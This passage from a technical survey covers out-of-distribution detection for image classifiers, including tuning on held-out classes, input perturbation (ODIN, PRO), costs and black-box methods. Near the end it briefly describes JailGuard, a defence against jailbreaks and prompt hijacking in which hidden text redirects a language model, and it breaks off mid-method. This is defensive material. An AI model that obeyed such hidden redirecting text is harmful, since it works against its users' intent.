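The new method needs only the network's own training data. The developer hides some of the classes from a copy of the network and treats them as anomalies. For a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. The developer picks a number M of classes to hold out, say two, and draws them at random. Suppose they are cat and ship.
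2. The developer trains a new network with the same architecture on the other eight classes. Cats and ships are now unfamiliar to this network.
3. The developer repeats this with other random pairs, such as frog and truck, to get N networks.
4. For each network, the developer draws S tuning sets, each with equal numbers of normal pictures and simulated anomalies.
5. For any candidate settings φ, the developer computes a loss L, such as the negative of the AUROC, on every tuning set, and averages the results:

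 ℓ(φ | M) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/S) Σⱼ L(φ; network i, tuning set j)

6. A search finds the settings with the lowest average loss. Mondal and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next.
7. The developer repeats all this for other values of M, draws fresh tuning sets from the same splits, and keeps the M whose best settings do best on them.
8. The chosen settings go into a detector on the original ten-class network. The developer no longer needs the other networks.

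Here is step 5 for ReAct's percentile p, with invented AUROCs and three splits:

| Held-out classes | p = 80 | p = 90 | p = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, ship | 84 | 88 | 87 |
| Frog, truck | 88 | 90 | 86 |
| Bird, horse | 80 | 83 | 85 |
| Average | 84 | 87 | 86 |

A developer who held out only birds and horses would choose 99. Averaging over the splits gives 90, and the result depends less on one random draw.

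Holding out more classes (a larger M) makes the simulated anomalies more varied, but it also makes the retrained networks less like the one that the developer will deploy. In the experiments, M ranged from 1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 and from 50 to 300 on ImageNet.

The rule in step 7 compares losses from different tasks, so a low loss at some M may mean only that those simulated anomalies are easy to detect. On ImageNet-200, the rule selected the M with the lowest average AUROC on real anomalies for three of the five detectors (ASH, KNN and PLF), though the best M would have added less than a point in each case. PLF was more sensitive to M on ImageNet, where its average on the ResNet-50 ranged from 85.1% to 87.3%.

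### Noise images and attacked pictures as substitutes

Mondal and colleagues compared their method with two others that need less computation and no retraining. One uses noise images as the anomalies, as Sun and colleagues did. The other uses normal pictures attacked with FGSM, as Lee and colleagues did for the Mahalanobis detector in 2018.

Each substitute has a level that must be chosen. For noise, the level is the standard deviation σ, and they tried 32, 64 and 128 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255. For FGSM, it is the step size, and they tried 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. They report that the level makes a significant difference and that earlier work seems to have picked it by hand. They chose it by resampling, as they did for M. This has the same weakness, because the level at which fake anomalies are easiest to detect may not give the settings that work best on real ones.

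They tested five detectors that leave the input unaltered. ReAct, ASH and KNN each have one setting. For KNN, this is K, and the detector measures the distance from a picture's features to those of its K-th nearest training picture. VRA has three settings, which control how it removes small activations, adds a constant to medium ones and caps large ones. PLF, which two of the researchers had helped develop, reshapes the activations with three straight-line segments described by seven numbers.

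The table gives three AUROCs for each network, each averaged over all the test datasets. The first is from tuning on noise images, the second from tuning on FGSM images, and the third from tuning on held-out classes.

| Detector (settings) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (1) | 89.3 / 89.0 / 89.8 | 76.8 / 79.2 / 80.7 | 88.0 / 87.5 / 87.5 | 87.2 / 85.0 / 86.6 | 79.8 / 81.8 / 81.5 |
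| ASH (1) | 77.9 / 81.0 / 79.8 | 79.1 / 79.2 / 79.0 | 87.2 / 89.4 / 88.4 | 87.6 / 88.6 / 88.4 | 83.0 / 82.4 / 82.7 |
| KNN (1) | 92.0 / 92.0 / 92.0 | 81.5 / 81.5 / 81.6 | 87.7 / 88.3 / 87.5 | 71.4 / 82.6 / 82.6 | 71.0 / 71.0 / 71.3 |
| VRA (3) | 74.5 / 89.0 / 89.8 | 68.7 / 79.1 / 80.8 | 86.1 / 87.7 / 88.5 | 82.3 / 83.2 / 85.2 | 81.0 / 80.4 / 81.1 |
| PLF (7) | 86.0 / 87.6 / 89.3 | 67.6 / 80.1 / 80.9 | 81.5 / 80.3 / 87.1 | 84.5 / 84.2 / 86.4 | 80.0 / 77.8 / 80.8 |

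For VRA and PLF, held-out classes give the best average on all five networks, though the lead over the better substitute ranges from almost nothing to more than five points. For the three detectors with one setting, no method is consistently best. The individual test collections show the same pattern. Held-out classes win 39 of the 54 comparisons for VRA and PLF but only 32 of 81 for the others, not far above the third we would expect if the three methods were equally good. (The paper's text says that PLF did best with held-out classes on all five collections for the ImageNet ResNet-50, but its table shows three.)

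Mondal and colleagues suggest that detectors with many settings overfit the substitutes for real anomalies. PLF has seven settings, so tuning can easily fit it to peculiarities of random noise. In the CIFAR-100 tests, PLF tuned on noise detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 51.8%, barely better than guessing, compared with 78.7% after tuning on held-out classes.

Tuning with noise can also fail when there is only one setting to tune. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, it left KNN eleven points behind the other two methods, probably because noise looks so unlike a photograph that many values of K detect it equally well, so there is little basis for choosing among them.

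Better tuning doesn't guarantee that a detector will beat the softmax baseline, which has nothing to tune. On CIFAR-10, the baseline averages 89.8% over the same six collections in Zhang and colleagues' results. ReAct and VRA only match that average when tuned with held-out classes, and ASH stays about ten points lower. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, where the baseline averages 81.5%, all five detectors beat it when tuned this way.

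### Whether held-out classes resemble real anomalies

Held-out classes come from the same dataset as the normal ones, so they are near-OOD. Mondal and colleagues conjecture that a detector tuned on these hard cases will also catch the easier far-OOD ones. Their comparison with OpenOOD's own tuning lets us check this. These are the AUROCs for the ImageNet ResNet-50, first with tuning on OpenImage-O pictures and then on held-out classes:

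| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 77.4 → 77.4 | 93.7 → 92.6 |
| ASH | 78.2 → 78.2 | 95.7 → 95.3 |
| KNN | 71.1 → 71.5 | 90.2 → 89.9 |
| VRA | 77.8 → 75.3 | 94.9 → 91.9 |
| PLF | 76.8 → 78.1 | 95.3 → 91.9 |

Four of the five detectors match or slightly improve on their near-OOD results, but all five do worse on far-OOD pictures, so the settings that suit hard anomalies are evidently not always the best for easy ones. Mondal and colleagues conclude that their method works "without an appreciable performance loss", which is fair for the detectors with one setting. For PLF, however, the share of pairs in which a far-OOD anomaly outscores a normal picture rises from 4.7% to 8.1%. The OpenOOD figures also benefit from the preview, since OpenImage-O is one of the three far-OOD test collections.

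The problem is clearest with textures. On the same network, PLF detects them with an AUROC of 95.4% after tuning on noise but 90.3% after tuning on held-out classes. ImageNet classes are usually kinds of objects, and noise is arguably closer to a texture than an unfamiliar object is.

The assumption is more plausible when the expected anomalies are new classes. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*, applied the method to networks that identify radio transmitters from small hardware quirks in their signals. The main anomaly is a transmitter missing from the training set, so a held-out transmitter is a natural stand-in. They report results comparable to tuning on true OOD data and far better than the substitutes. But holding out transmitters does not simulate signal drift over time or differences between receivers. Mondal and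 Sundaramoorthi also caution that more flexible detectors can overfit the data they are tuned on.

None of these experiments tested adversarial inputs. An adversarially altered image of a panda still belongs to a known class, so there is little reason to expect a detector tuned on held-out classes to catch it. The experiments also left out detectors with a gradient step. A developer could use held-out classes to choose ODIN's ε, which would measure the separation that Generalized ODIN's rule has to assume, but Mondal and colleagues did not try this.

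### The cost of retraining

The detector is still post-hoc because the deployed network never changes, but the developer has to train many other networks. Mondal and colleagues retrained one network per split, using 50 splits for CIFAR-10, 80 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for each ImageNet architecture. They report that each experiment took about 30 minutes on a workstation. They tested only convolutional networks and expect the amount of computation to be a problem for large language models and for tasks such as segmentation, which labels every pixel.

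The developer can't use the original network with cats as the anomaly, because that network has already learned to recognise them. The detector's own data must exclude cats too. KNN stores the features of training pictures, so a held-out cat picture will have close neighbours if the stored features still include cats. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that including the held-out class in the data used to fit the detector can make detection collapse. Its check for this problem flagged 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated setups and 1 of 32 clean ones.

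Retraining also requires the original training data, which a developer who downloads a trained network may not have. The network must have enough classes that some can be held out. If it only separates infected blood cells from healthy ones, holding out one class leaves only the other, so the network has nothing to distinguish.

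## Input perturbation on ImageNet and in the 2025 PRO method

Most of the evidence for the gradient step comes from CIFAR images, which are 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet photographs are much larger and fall into 1,000 classes, and developers now train classifiers in many ways. The step has a weaker record under these conditions. PRO, a detector from 2025, still uses the gradient but perturbs the input in the opposite direction to ODIN.

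### No gain for ODIN on ImageNet in 2021

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, compared several detectors on a 101-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They found that perturbing the input did not further improve ODIN on ImageNet, so they set ε to 0. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they set ε to 0.004.

ODIN in their ImageNet results therefore uses only temperature scaling, with T = 1000. Its FPR averaged 73.0% over four OOD collections, compared with 77.0% for the softmax baseline and 71.0% for the energy score. They give no results for other values of ε, so the perturbation step may have hurt detection or had no effect. They kept a small step of 0.001, tuned on FGSM samples, for the Mahalanobis detector, which had an FPR of 81.7%.

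### Gradients without an altered input

Huang and colleagues' own detector, GradNorm, takes the gradient with respect to the network's weights instead of the pixels. It uses the size of that gradient as the score and never changes the image.

A gradient needs something to differentiate. GradNorm uses the difference between the predicted probabilities p and a uniform distribution u, which gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C:

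S(x) = ‖∂D(u ‖ p)/∂w‖₁

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and w is the weights of the last layer. If h is the list of features entering that layer, the score simplifies to

S(x) = (1/C) · U · V, where U = Σᵢ |hᵢ| and V = Σⱼ |1 − C·pⱼ|

U measures how active the features are, and V measures how far the prediction is from uniform. The panda and the car in the first section had identical probabilities, so V is 3.62 for both. If the panda's features add up to 6 and the car's to 2, their scores are 7.2 and 2.4. A forward pass produces every number in this formula, so GradNorm doesn't need a backward pass.

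On the ImageNet ResNet, GradNorm had an average FPR of 54.7%, compared with 71.0% for U alone and 73.2% for V alone. GradNorm has no setting that a developer must tune on anomalies. However, Huang and colleagues compared different norms, layers and temperatures on the same four OOD collections, and the published design did best on average.

### PRO: taking the lowest score nearby

Chen and colleagues presented Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection, or PRO, at the CVPR conference in 2025. They expect a small, hostile change to lower the score of an unfamiliar picture more than that of a normal one. For any score g, the ideal PRO score is the lowest value within a distance ε of the picture:

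g*(x) = min g(x + δ), over all changes δ of at most ε per pixel value

Searching every possible change is impossible, so PRO approximates the minimum with K gradient steps:

1. Score the original picture, x₀.
2. Compute the gradient of the score and move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the score:

 xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ε · sign(∇g(xₜ))

3. Score the altered picture.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the picture has moved K times.
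5. Use the lowest of the K + 1 scores, including the original, and accept the picture if it is above the threshold.

The published algorithm does not move the perturbed image back towards the original, so after K steps a pixel value can have changed by up to K × ε, which is more than the formula for g* allows.

Here are invented softmax scores for three pictures with K = 3:

| Picture | Original | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | PRO score |
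|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal dog | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Unfamiliar wolf | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Unusual but normal dog | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The wolf starts with the highest score, so no threshold on the original scores can reject it while accepting the dogs. With PRO, a threshold of 0.80 separates it from the first dog. PRO keeps the lowest score it finds because a step can overshoot and raise the score again, as the wolf's third step does. PRO fails on normal pictures whose scores fall as easily as those of anomalies, so it wrongly flags the unusual dog.

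### Why opposite steps can both work

A small step changes a score by about ε times the gradient norm. ODIN raises the score, which helps only if normal images have larger gradients than anomalies. PRO lowers it, so it requires the opposite. For the same score, network and kind of anomaly, a small step can therefore help in only one direction.

Softmax scores at T = 1 give PRO an advantage. They flatten out near 100%, where most normal images score, so a small perturbation hardly changes their scores. But PRO also worked on CIFAR-10 at T = 1000, where this flattening disappears, so the flattening cannot be the only reason PRO works.

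The better direction can also depend on the anomaly. On an ordinary CIFAR-100 network, temperature scaling without a step had an AUROC of 77.3% for handwritten digits and 79.8% for house numbers. ODIN raised the AUROC for digits to 83.8% and lowered it for house numbers to 74.5%. PRO with a temperature had the opposite effect, lowering it for digits to 76.3% and raising it for house numbers to 85.5%. The temperatures may differ between methods, but the pattern is the one expected from the argument about gradients. An operator who doesn't know which anomalies to expect can't tell which direction to choose.

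### Results on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues applied PRO to four scores computed from the softmax probabilities: the highest probability, the highest probability after temperature scaling, the entropy, and a generalised entropy called GEN. They used the OpenOOD benchmark, with an ordinary network and with networks trained to be more robust, including LRR (learning rate rewinding). The table shows the FPR for two of the scores, first without PRO and then with it.

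| Anomalies | Ordinary, softmax | Ordinary, GEN | LRR, softmax | LRR, GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 53.1 → 38.2 | 58.8 → 37.4 | 44.9 → 30.9 | 60.0 → 29.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 43.3 → 32.2 | 48.6 → 30.4 | 34.6 → 24.6 | 46.2 → 22.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 23.6 → 28.7 | 23.0 → 24.1 | 19.7 → 27.8 | 12.5 → 13.2 |
| House numbers | 25.8 → 22.3 | 28.1 → 19.2 | 38.5 → 22.9 | 63.8 → 13.0 |
| Textures | 35.0 → 32.9 | 40.7 → 34.9 | 22.5 → 27.1 | 27.0 → 20.9 |
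| Scenes | 42.5 → 33.9 | 47.0 → 31.7 | 36.9 → 24.9 | 47.6 → 20.4 |
| Average | 37.2 → 31.4 | 41.0 → 29.6 | 32.9 → 26.4 | 42.9 → 19.8 |

(These figures, like the ones from the same paper in the ODIN section, probably follow the benchmark's convention, which treats anomalies as the positive class.)

PRO lowers the FPR in 19 of the 24 comparisons and raises it for handwritten digits in all four columns. The reductions are large for the near-OOD collections, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where ODIN did badly. The AUROC changes less. For the plain softmax score, it rises from 89.8% to 90.1% on the ordinary network and stays at 91.6% on LRR. For GEN, it rises from 90.3% to 91.8% on the ordinary network and from 92.1% to 95.0% on LRR.

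KNN measures the distance to stored training features and does not perturb the input. On the ordinary network, it had an average FPR of 27.5% and an AUROC of 92.2%, slightly better than any version of PRO. PRO did clearly better than KNN on LRR, where KNN's FPR was 30.0%.

### What robust training contributes

Chen and colleagues argue that adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered to mislead it, should suit PRO. If the average training loss stays below L even under the worst small change, the average softmax score of normal pictures under such a change stays above exp(−L), or about 0.90 when L = 0.1. Training gives unfamiliar pictures no such protection, so their scores can still fall. The proof covers only normal pictures, and for anomalies Chen and colleagues rely on measured score changes.

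The experiments fit this argument loosely. The paper describes its robust networks as adversarially trained, but Chen and colleagues chose them mainly for their robustness to common corruptions of the image, which doesn't guarantee a low loss under the worst small change. The large gain also appears on only one of the four robust CIFAR-10 networks. These are the Chen and colleagues averages for the other three, again without and with PRO:

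| Robust network | Softmax, FPR | GEN, FPR | GEN, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRR-CARD-Deck | 21.4 → 23.1 | 21.4 → 23.9 | 93.7 → 94.1 |
| Binary-CARD-Deck | 25.2 → 29.1 | 25.2 → 27.2 | 92.6 → 92.7 |
| AugMix-ResNeXt | 25.2 → 25.1 | 24.2 → 23.9 | 93.2 → 93.4 |

The first two are ensembles, which combine several networks. LRR-CARD-Deck has an FPR of 21.4% with the plain softmax score, close to the 19.8% that PRO reaches with GEN on LRR. A developer who can choose the classifier may gain more from that choice than from adding PRO.

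On the ordinary CIFAR-100 network, PRO raised the softmax score's AUROC by about half a point for both near-OOD and far-OOD images, and GEN's by less than 0.2 points.

### Results on ImageNet

PRO's advantage mostly disappears on ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs without and with PRO for an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with PixMix, the data augmentation described in the first section.

| Score | Ordinary, near-OOD | Ordinary, far-OOD | PixMix, near-OOD | PixMix, far-OOD |
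|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.0 → 76.9 | 85.2 → 85.5 | 76.9 → 77.7 | 85.6 → 87.2 |
| Softmax with temperature | 77.1 → 76.5 | 87.6 → 89.6 | 78.0 → 78.8 | 87.6 → 88.9 |
| Entropy | 77.4 → 77.7 | 88.0 → 87.9 | 78.4 → 78.8 | 88.4 → 88.5 |
| GEN | 76.9 → 76.6 | 89.8 → 89.3 | 77.8 → 78.2 | 89.5 → 89.4 |

On the ordinary network, PRO improves four of the eight results and worsens the other four. Its largest gain, two points for far-OOD pictures, probably has little to do with perturbation, because the published ImageNet settings for that score are a temperature of 10 and a single step of 0.00001, which barely changes the picture. This is close to the ε = 0 that Huang and colleagues chose four years earlier. With PixMix training, PRO improves seven of the eight results, but most of the gains are below one point.

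Chen and colleagues acknowledge that detectors such as ASH and ReAct work best on ImageNet. ASH's ResNet-50 results in the previous section are better than any of PRO's on the ordinary network, especially for far-OOD pictures.

ODIN had mixed results on the ordinary ImageNet network. Its AUROC was 74.8% for near-OOD pictures, below the softmax baseline, but 89.5% for far-OOD pictures, more than four points above it. (The paper's supplement states that ODIN did worse than the baseline on far-OOD pictures for all the ImageNet networks. Its own table shows this only for PixMix.)

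Chen and colleagues attribute PRO's weakness to the number of classes. Under the same perturbation, the scores of normal pictures fell further on networks with more classes, so more of them were like the unusual dog. The comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 supports this explanation, because their pictures are the same size. But an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR picture, and each value adds to the effect of the step, so picture size may also contribute.

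### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

PRO has two settings of its own, the step size ε and the number of steps K. Chen and colleagues searched step sizes from about 0.00005 to 0.01 and allowed at most seven steps to limit computation. They chose the values on OpenOOD's validation data, which includes OOD images, so PRO as published needs anomaly samples for tuning. Once its settings are fixed, it needs no training data.

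The best settings vary with the dataset and the score. For the softmax score, the paper lists three steps of 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, five of 0.001 on CIFAR-100 and three of 0.0005 on ImageNet. For entropy on CIFAR-10, it lists a single step of 0.001. Temperature scaling and GEN add more settings, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this makes PRO's ImageNet results with those scores more dependent on the validation images.

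The PRO paper recommends a small ε because, with small values, detection on CIFAR-10 improved steadily with more steps. A developer without OOD samples could start from that advice, but it comes from ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Generalized ODIN's rule can't help, because it picks the ε that gives normal images the highest total score. PRO can only lower scores, so the rule would always pick the smallest step or none. Hiding known classes to simulate anomalies, as in the previous section, could work in principle, but the paper doesn't test it.

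### Fifty-six networks with the same architecture

The differences between LRR and the other robust networks are part of a wider pattern. The January 2026 study *One Model, Many Behaviors* covers 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet and differing only in training strategy. The anomalies come from eight collections in four groups: near-OOD, far-OOD, extreme (such as handwritten digits) and synthetic.

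In an analysis of variance of AUROC, the group of anomalies accounts for 34% of the variance, the pairing of network and detector for 21%, the network alone for 10% and the detector alone for 7%. Without the near-OOD collections, which are hard for nearly every detector, the pairing accounts for about a third. A detector's average performance is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on a particular network.

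The effect can be large, as it was for ReAct. With photographs of plants and animals as the anomalies, its FPR was 16.8% on the standard network. It rose to 40.5% after training with MixUp, which blends pictures, and to 58.5% with CutMix. With TorchVision 2, a recipe that combines MixUp and CutMix with other techniques, it reached 88.6%. TorchVision 2 also produced the most accurate of the 56 classifiers, with 80.9% accuracy compared with 76.2% for the standard network. These recipes compress the network's features and remove the pattern of large activations that ReAct relies on.

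The study tests little input perturbation. It leaves out PRO and runs the Mahalanobis detector without its gradient step. It includes ODIN, with ε chosen from 0.0014 and 0.0028 on a validation set of normal and OOD images. Zero wasn't an option, so ODIN had to alter the image even on networks where temperature scaling alone would have worked better. The detectors with the best average ranks, SCALE, Gram, NNGuide, ASH and fDBD, all score the unaltered image.

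GradNorm avoids perturbation but was still unreliable. It was among the weaker detectors, and it did about as well on the standard network as on any other. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, its far-OOD AUROC fell from 90.3% on the standard network to 72.3% on the one trained with PixMix.

The study also includes networks trained on adversarially perturbed images, which are closer to what Chen and colleagues' proof requires. Mild adversarial training left the average AUROC over all 21 detectors at about 89%. The strongest version lowered it to 70.6% and reduced classification accuracy to 54.6%. PRO might be an exception to this drop in average AUROC, but it would have to make up a large loss.

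Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also found that the best detectors depend on the trained network. They measured eight geometric properties of a network's features, such as how tightly each class clusters around its mean, and used them to predict a shortlist of detectors without OOD data for that network. They fitted the predictor on one architecture and tested it on another. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the ideal choice was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector, but the developer still has to choose from the shortlist.

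### When altering the input helps

Perturbation is most justified when the classifier is small and has few classes, the score is based on softmax probabilities, and the anomalies resemble the training data. Under these conditions, PRO reduced the FPR substantially, even on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. PRO also suits a developer who has downloaded a network without its training data, because KNN and the Mahalanobis detector need features from that data, whereas PRO needs only the network and its gradients.

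The case against input perturbation is stronger for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Huang and colleagues found that it didn't help ODIN, and PRO made half of the results worse. Each PRO step adds a backward and a forward pass, and detectors that work on activations do better on the original image. Neither direction of perturbation suits every anomaly, and the published ways of choosing PRO's settings use OOD samples. Chen and colleagues tested PRO only on unfamiliar images, so its value against adversarial inputs is unknown.

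The sensible default for an ImageNet-sized classifier is to leave the image unaltered. If the classifier is small, a developer with representative OOD samples could try perturbing inputs in both directions on the network they plan to deploy, and should include a step size of zero among the candidates.

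## What deployment costs with and without preprocessing

A detector spends most of its time running the network, so counting passes gives a good first estimate of its running time. Suppose a forward pass takes 10 milliseconds (ms) and a backward pass 20 ms.

| Detector | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time per picture | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 1 | 0 | 10 ms | 100 |
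| ODIN | 2 | 1 | 40 ms | 25 |
| Mahalanobis with the step, four layers | 5 | 4 | up to 130 ms | about 8 |
| PRO, five steps | 6 | 5 | 160 ms | about 6 |

The first forward pass also produces the classification, so the operator must run it with or without a detector. The Mahalanobis figure is an upper limit because the passes for an early layer can stop at that layer.

A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 ms to process each frame. The softmax baseline runs well within that limit, but ODIN exceeds it. A second processor wouldn't speed up ODIN on a single frame, because each pass depends on the result of the one before. PRO's 11 passes also have to run in sequence. The Mahalanobis detector's four layers can be processed independently, so four processors could cut its time to about 40 ms.

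### Measured running times

In *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Macêdo and colleagues timed input preprocessing on CIFAR-sized images, one at a time. The table below gives their results in milliseconds for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with the time for preprocessing alone in the last column.

| Network | Processor | Softmax baseline | Preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CPU | 18.1 | 242.4 |
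| DenseNet | GPU | 11.6 | 39.2 |
| ResNet | CPU | 22.3 | 250.4 |
| ResNet | GPU | 4.5 | 15.4 |

On the GPU, preprocessing takes a little over three times as long as the baseline, roughly as expected from the number of passes. On the CPU it takes 11 to 13 times as long, which the number of passes does not explain. The ResNet on the GPU could preprocess every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video, at least for pictures this small, while the same network on the CPU would manage about four pictures a second. Macêdo and colleagues presume that energy use rises in the same proportion, but they did not measure it.

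In *Gradient Short-Circuit*, Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) compared more detectors on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, again one image at a time. The results are relative to the softmax baseline, which is set to 1.

| Detector | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| ReAct | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| ODIN | 3.05 | 2.00 |
| Mahalanobis | 3.15 | 2.10 |
| KNN | 4.63 | 3.30 |

(The same paper prints identical detection results for several detectors on two different ImageNet networks, so its numbers call for some caution.)

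KNN does not alter the picture, but it is still the slowest of the five because it compares every picture with stored training features. Dropping the gradient step therefore guarantees a fast detector only if no other slow step replaces it.

ODIN's factor of three is lower than the four expected from counting passes, plausibly because ODIN doesn't need gradients for the weights. During training, a backward pass computes gradients for both the weights and the activations, which takes about twice as long as a forward pass. ODIN needs only the gradients that lead back to the pixels. Software that skips the weight gradients could cut the 40 ms in the first table to about 30, which would just fit into the time of one video frame but leave almost none for loading the picture. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* uses the factor of four, putting ODIN's added arithmetic for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet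 at 300% of a forward pass and the softmax baseline's at less than 0.0001%.

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) describes a detector that scores 25 perturbed copies of each picture without using gradients to choose the changes. The copies don't depend on one another, so a GPU can process them as one batch. On CIFAR-10 pictures this took 11.4 ms, compared with 9.6 ms for the softmax baseline. The time is this low because the GPU has idle capacity. The detector still does the arithmetic of 25 forward passes, so batching would help much less on a busy server and may not reduce the energy bill at all.

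*TINS* (2026) computes gradients while in use, to adjust text prompts instead of the image. Forty steps lower its false positive rate from 21.8% to 6.7%, but they also slow it from 263 to 105 frames a second and use about 2 gigabytes more memory. A detector can therefore compute gradients and still keep up with video on a fast enough GPU.

### Changing the training loss instead

Macêdo and colleagues avoid both the step and its tuning by training the classifier with a different loss, called IsoMax. The network learns one reference point, or prototype, for each class. If dᵢ is the distance from a picture's features to the prototype of class i, the class probabilities are

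pᵢ = exp(−E · dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−E · dⱼ)

The developer sets the constant E to 10 during training and to 1 afterwards. Suppose a picture of a panda lies at distance 1.0 from the panda prototype and 1.8 from each of two other prototypes. With E = 10, its probability of being a panda is 99.9%, so the training loss is low. With E = 1, the probability is 53%. The probabilities for normal pictures therefore no longer cluster near 100%, which leaves more room to rank the pictures. The detector's score is the negative entropy of the probabilities, Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, and computing it takes one forward pass.

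IsoMax's effect on detection varies. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the share of house numbers detected at 95% TPR from 32.1% to 77.1%. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the share rose only from 20.5% to 23.6%. Classification accuracy hardly changed. When ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector were tuned on adversarial samples, IsoMax had a higher AUROC than ODIN in all 18 comparisons but a lower AUROC than the Mahalanobis detector in 13.

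Macêdo and colleagues used E = 10 throughout, without tuning it for each dataset. They chose that value after seeing that detection of OOD images stopped improving there, so the design relied to some extent on anomalies.

Adding ODIN's two changes to networks trained with IsoMax, and tuning them on OOD samples, raised the average share of anomalies caught on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet from 45.1% to 83.1%. A developer with time to spare and representative anomalies can therefore still gain from ODIN after changing the loss. If retraining is possible, IsoMax alone gives a developer with neither a better detector than the softmax baseline, with no extra computation at run time.

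### Access to the network

Running time is irrelevant if the operator can't get the numbers that a detector needs.

| What the operator can read | Detectors that become possible |
|---|---|
| Class probabilities | Softmax baseline, entropy |
| Logits | Energy score |
| Hidden layers | Plain Mahalanobis, KNN, Gram, ReAct, ASH |
| Gradients for the pixels | ODIN, PRO, Mahalanobis with the step |

ReAct and ASH also have to change activations before the network computes its logits, or repeat the last layer's calculation outside it.

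The gradient step also requires the original image. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* compares 11 scores, computing ten from stored features and only ODIN from raw pixels. An operator who keeps only the features can rescore old inputs with a new feature-based detector, but not with ODIN.

Many developers can now reach a model only through a remote interface that returns its outputs. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (Lee, Byun and colleagues, 2024) presents MixDiff, a detector designed for this situation. MixDiff blends the input with another picture, which doesn't require gradients. In the paper's example, a classifier with no "train" category labels a photograph of a train "bus" with high confidence.

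1. The operator sends the photograph to the model and gets the label "bus".
2. The operator blends the photograph with an unrelated picture, such as one of a camel, and sends the blend.
3. The operator does the same with known photographs of buses. This part can happen in advance.
4. MixDiff compares the model's uncertainty about the two kinds of blend. If the blended train causes much more uncertainty than the blended buses, the original was probably not a bus.

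With N pictures to blend in and R blending ratios, the score is

MixDiff = (1/RN) Σᵣ Σᵢ (sᵢᵣ − s*ᵢᵣ)

where s is the uncertainty for the incoming picture's blends and s* is the uncertainty for the known pictures' blends. The operator adds a multiple of this to an ordinary score, such as entropy.

MixDiff needs N × R additional calls for every incoming picture, where N is the number of auxiliary pictures mixed with it and R is the number of mixing ratios. Ten auxiliary pictures and three ratios would mean 30 additional calls, which can run in parallel but still multiply the bill by 31. MixDiff raised the average AUROC over five tests from 87.5% to 88.9% for the softmax score and from 89.1% to 90.0% for entropy. On CIFAR-100, two additional calls were enough for some improvement. Lee, Byun and colleagues chose the settings once, on a separate collection of photographs, and kept them for every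 test. MixDiff can also run when the service returns only labels.

Temperature scaling can be done with probabilities alone, contrary to the claim that it needs the logits. It needs only the differences between logits, which can be recovered from the logarithms of the probabilities if the service returns every class with enough decimal places. An operator can therefore use ODIN's temperature without its gradient step, with one call.

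### Text and attacks on language models

Words can't change by small amounts, so ODIN's pixel step has no direct counterpart for text. A language model does turn each word into a list of numbers, and a developer could use the gradient to shift those numbers slightly. The developer couldn't type the shifted numbers into a prompt and would have to feed them directly into the network, which again requires access to its internals.

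MixDiff handles text by joining two passages end to end. On four collections of user requests, this raised the average AUROC for entropy from 89.4% to 89.9%. Joining long passages is a problem because a language model's running time grows faster than the length of its input.

A detector that leaves the text alone can add little computing time. *AP-OOD* (2026) works on the output of the encoder, the part of a summarisation model that reads the text before another part writes the summary. In the paper's measurements, the detector takes less than a fifth of the combined time for detector and encoder, and the encoder takes about a tenth of the model's total time, so the detector adds less than 3% to the total. Rejecting an unfamiliar text before the model starts writing saves far more time than the detector adds.

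*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) detects attacks on language models by altering the prompt. It covers jailbreaks, which make a model produce content it should refuse, and hijacking, in which text hidden in the input redirects the model to a different task. Its premise, similar to PRO's, is that an attack depends on careful wording, so small changes are more likely to break the attack than to disturb an ordinary question.

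1. JailGuard makes eight altered copies of the prompt, for instance by inserting characters, replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into another language and back.
2. It sends the copies to the model and measures how similar each response is to every other.
3. For response i, it divides these similarities by their sum, which gives a distribution Qᵢ.
4. It compares the distributions in pairs, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

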